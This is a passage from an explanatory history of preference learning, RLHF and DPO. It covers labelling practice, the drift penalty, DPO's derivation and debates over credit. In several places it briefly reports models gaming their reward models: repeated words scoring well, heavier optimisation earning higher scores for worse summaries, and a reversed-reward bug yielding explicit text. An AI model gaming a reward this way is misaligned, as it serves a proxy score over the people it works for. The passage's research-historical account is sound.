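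People can also compare more pieces of text at once. Exoskeleton wearers had trouble remembering more than two walks, whereas a labeller can reread nine responses. Since the labeller has to read the prompt anyway, each extra response adds relatively little work. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but those pairs aren't independent. There are 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent comparisons could carry up to 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

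Companies sell labels like these in bulk, which changed how researchers collected them. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected labels while the model trained, as in 2017, and tried to keep at least 1,000 questions waiting with the labelling company Scale AI. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers before anyone noticed the problem. Collecting labels during training brought no benefit on the writing-style tasks. On summaries, people preferred the model trained this way about 65% of the time, though this compared single runs, which could differ by chance. The team recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

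Buying comparisons in bulk from contractors also changed whose preferences the reward represents. A car can learn what one passenger wants, but InstructGPT's reward model combines the answers of about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average answer may be the wrong target, for example when a text affects a minority group whose members would judge it differently.

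### The ingredients

Much of the method is older than robot learning:

- In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used comparisons to measure attitudes.
- In 1929 Ernst Zermelo published what became the Bradley–Terry formula, as a way to rate chess players.
- Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments by their information gain in 1956.
- Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features.
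- Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani inferred a posterior over hidden utilities from comparisons in 2005.

Language-model training also added two methods from work on generating sequences. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le showed in 2015 that first training a network on unlabelled text helps it learn language tasks. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues penalised a pretrained music-writing network for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

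| Ingredient | Earliest known source | From robotics? | Kept for language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Thurstone, 1927 | No, psychology | Yes, often as rankings |
| Bradley–Terry loss | Zermelo, 1929, for the formula | No, chess ratings | Yes |
| Separate reward model | TAMER, 2009, for human feedback | No, machine learning | Often, but DPO drops it |
| Repeated collection | Akrour and colleagues, 2011, for comparisons | Partly, a machine-learning paper on robots | Yes, usually in batches |
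| Active selection | Lindley, 1956 | No, statistics | Rarely |
| Posterior over rewards | Chu and Ghahramani, 2005 | No, machine learning | Rarely |
| Hand-made features | Samuel, 1959 | No, a board game | No |
| Penalty for drifting | Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | Partly, a control-theory method applied to music | Yes |
| Pretrained policy | Dai and Le, 2015, for text | No, language research | Yes |

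Any row may have an older source. Listing the ingredients separately also understates the contribution of the preference-learning research of 2011 and 2012, which was to combine them in one loop.

Language-model training dropped hand-made features because pretraining supplies better ones. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model by taking a weighted sum of the language model's final-layer outputs. The last step therefore still uses the robotics formula R = w · x, but a network now computes x, and training adjusts the whole network.

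Language-model projects replaced the posterior with a single best estimate. The 2017 team had averaged about three reward networks. Stiennon and colleagues trained networks from three to ten random starting points and kept the one that best predicted people's choices. Without a measure of uncertainty, a program has less information for choosing questions, and these projects mostly didn't use active selection. Ziegler and colleagues suggested it for future batches. Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare, and went with what seemed best at the time. Researchers have since returned to active selection, with the conflicting results described earlier.

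### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for text like the text people have compared. In 2017 the remedy was to keep asking about the policy's newest behaviour. Language-model training added another one, which is to keep the policy close to where it started. For a prompt x and a response y, reinforcement learning maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the current model's probability of writing y, and π₀(y|x) is the starting model's. Suppose a response scores 2 and β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. If the current model is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write it, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23, which lowers the reward to 1.77. If it is a million times as likely, the penalty is 0.69 and the reward is 1.31.

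Without the penalty, Ziegler's model scored well by writing strings of repeated words. Stiennon and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and had people judge the results. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

A bug in Ziegler's code showed the separate effects of the two terms. It reversed the reward but left in place the term that keeps the model's output close to natural language. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent but sexually explicit text, because the instructions had told labellers to rate such text very low.

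The penalty makes sense only with a pretrained policy. A simulated robot that begins by twitching at random has no starting behaviour worth preserving.

### Research on translations and summaries

Other language researchers were already training text generators with reinforcement learning. Many used automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, but some used human judgements. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler learned rewards from people's feedback on translations in 2018, and Jaques and colleagues trained a dialogue model on signs of approval in conversations in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues name work on translation, dialogue and story writing among the influences on RLHF for language.

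The closest match is a 2019 study by Florian Böhm and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time as Ziegler's. Working outside OpenAI, they learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, rather than from comparisons, and trained a policy to maximize it. People preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE.

Ziegler and colleagues had also tried ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed. The same difficulties made comparisons attractive for robots.

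### Where DPO came from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They began with a known result: the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty is

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The starting model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then writes A 65% of the time and B 35%.

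For real text, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.59 for A and −0.41 for B. Both are 0.41 below the true reward, so the gap between them is still exactly 1. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, which driving researchers later applied to planners.

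The formula for the best policy has a link to robot control. Rafailov and colleagues cite four works for it, and the oldest is a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on reinforcement learning for robot control. Their method, reward-weighted regression, trains a policy to imitate past actions and gives more weight to those that received higher rewards. According to a note on contributions to the DPO project, Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that all three OpenAI projects had used, and Rafael Rafailov derived the DPO objective. However, the DPO team could have met the formula in either field, because two of the four works are about language models and Ziegler and colleagues had used it in 2019 to measure how far their training fell short of the ideal.

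"Direct Preference Optimization" cites the 2017 driving study, Ashesh Jain's work on correcting robot arms and a study of robots handing objects to people. It says that preference-based reinforcement learning generally estimates a score first and then optimises it. It does not cite an exception, Wilson's 2012 method, which inferred a target policy directly from comparisons.

In the same month, May 2023, Hejna and Sadigh released *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which also does without a separate reward function. It cites Akrour's first paper and Daniel's work on grasping, so its link to the older research is explicit. The two groups soon worked together, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp. Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, one of DPO's supervisors, worked with Sadigh on OpenVLA, a robot foundation model. Both also worked with Hejna, Sadigh and Knox, who had created TAMER, on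 the contrastive method for learning from regret. Their paper presents the method as the first of a new class for tasks with many steps. These collaborations appeared after DPO, so they show shared interests but not who influenced whom.

Later work also returned to the step-by-step view used in robotics. Standard RLHF treats each token as an action, whereas the original DPO derivation treats the whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) set out to resolve this mismatch in *From r to Q∗*.

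DPO's first results were good but not decisive. People preferred its summaries to those from standard reinforcement learning 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% or 47% of the time, depending on the wording of the prompt. DPO's simplicity probably did more to make it popular. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) emphasises that it is easier to implement and more stable to train. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO appeared. It took them until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made DPO widely popular.

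### Two published histories

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) starts the recent history with TAMER and the 2017 paper, and looks for deeper roots in economics, philosophy and optimal control. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey presents RLHF as building on preference-based reinforcement learning, so Akrour's and Fürnkranz's groups are central to its account.

The two accounts are written for different readers. Lambert writes for people who train language models, for whom RLHF is now one stage among several. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check, so it needs no human comparisons. Kaufmann's survey covers reinforcement learning more widely. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the 2012 paper on ranking actions, and so had reason to know that literature well and perhaps to give it prominence.

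The survey's account of where learning from comparisons began is better supported, because the 2017 team credited earlier work. Lambert's starting point makes more sense if any learned model of human feedback counts as RLHF. The boundary between the fields has since blurred. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses the older field's name, preference-based RL, for DPO and similar language-model methods.

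### Would RLHF have come anyway?

In the discussion of his 2023 essay, Christiano argued that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, no lab focused on making AI more capable had built RLHF, apart from those in the same circle of researchers. They were arguing about whether safety researchers had sped up AI, not about how much credit robotics deserved.

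Christiano and Habryka could both be right, since Christiano's claim has no deadline and Habryka's is about a particular date. Each has some support. Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF in 2022, but Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote its paper, had worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers, so the work came from the circle Habryka meant. Böhm's group and the translation researchers were outside that circle. They weren't building general assistants, but their work makes it less likely that the idea would have stayed undiscovered for long. Labs may also have held back because OpenAI was already publishing results they could copy. InstructGPT's paper had been out for almost nine months when ChatGPT appeared.

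If Christiano is right, the earlier robotics work matters mainly as evidence that the idea was within reach, and no single group, including Akrour's, was essential.

Papers on learning from comparisons had been in print for more than a decade by 2022, so publication alone was evidently not enough to get the large labs to use the method. They also needed capable language models, money for labels and someone determined to try. Habryka's argument therefore implies that the older papers had little effect by themselves. But if one small circle made the difference, anything that helped that circle matters more, including the clip comparisons it probably took from Wilson's group.

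Neither argument shows how much longer the 2017 team would have needed without Akrour's and Wilson's papers. The delay might have been short, because Christiano had described most of the loop by about 2015, but this can't be determined from when other labs adopted RLHF.
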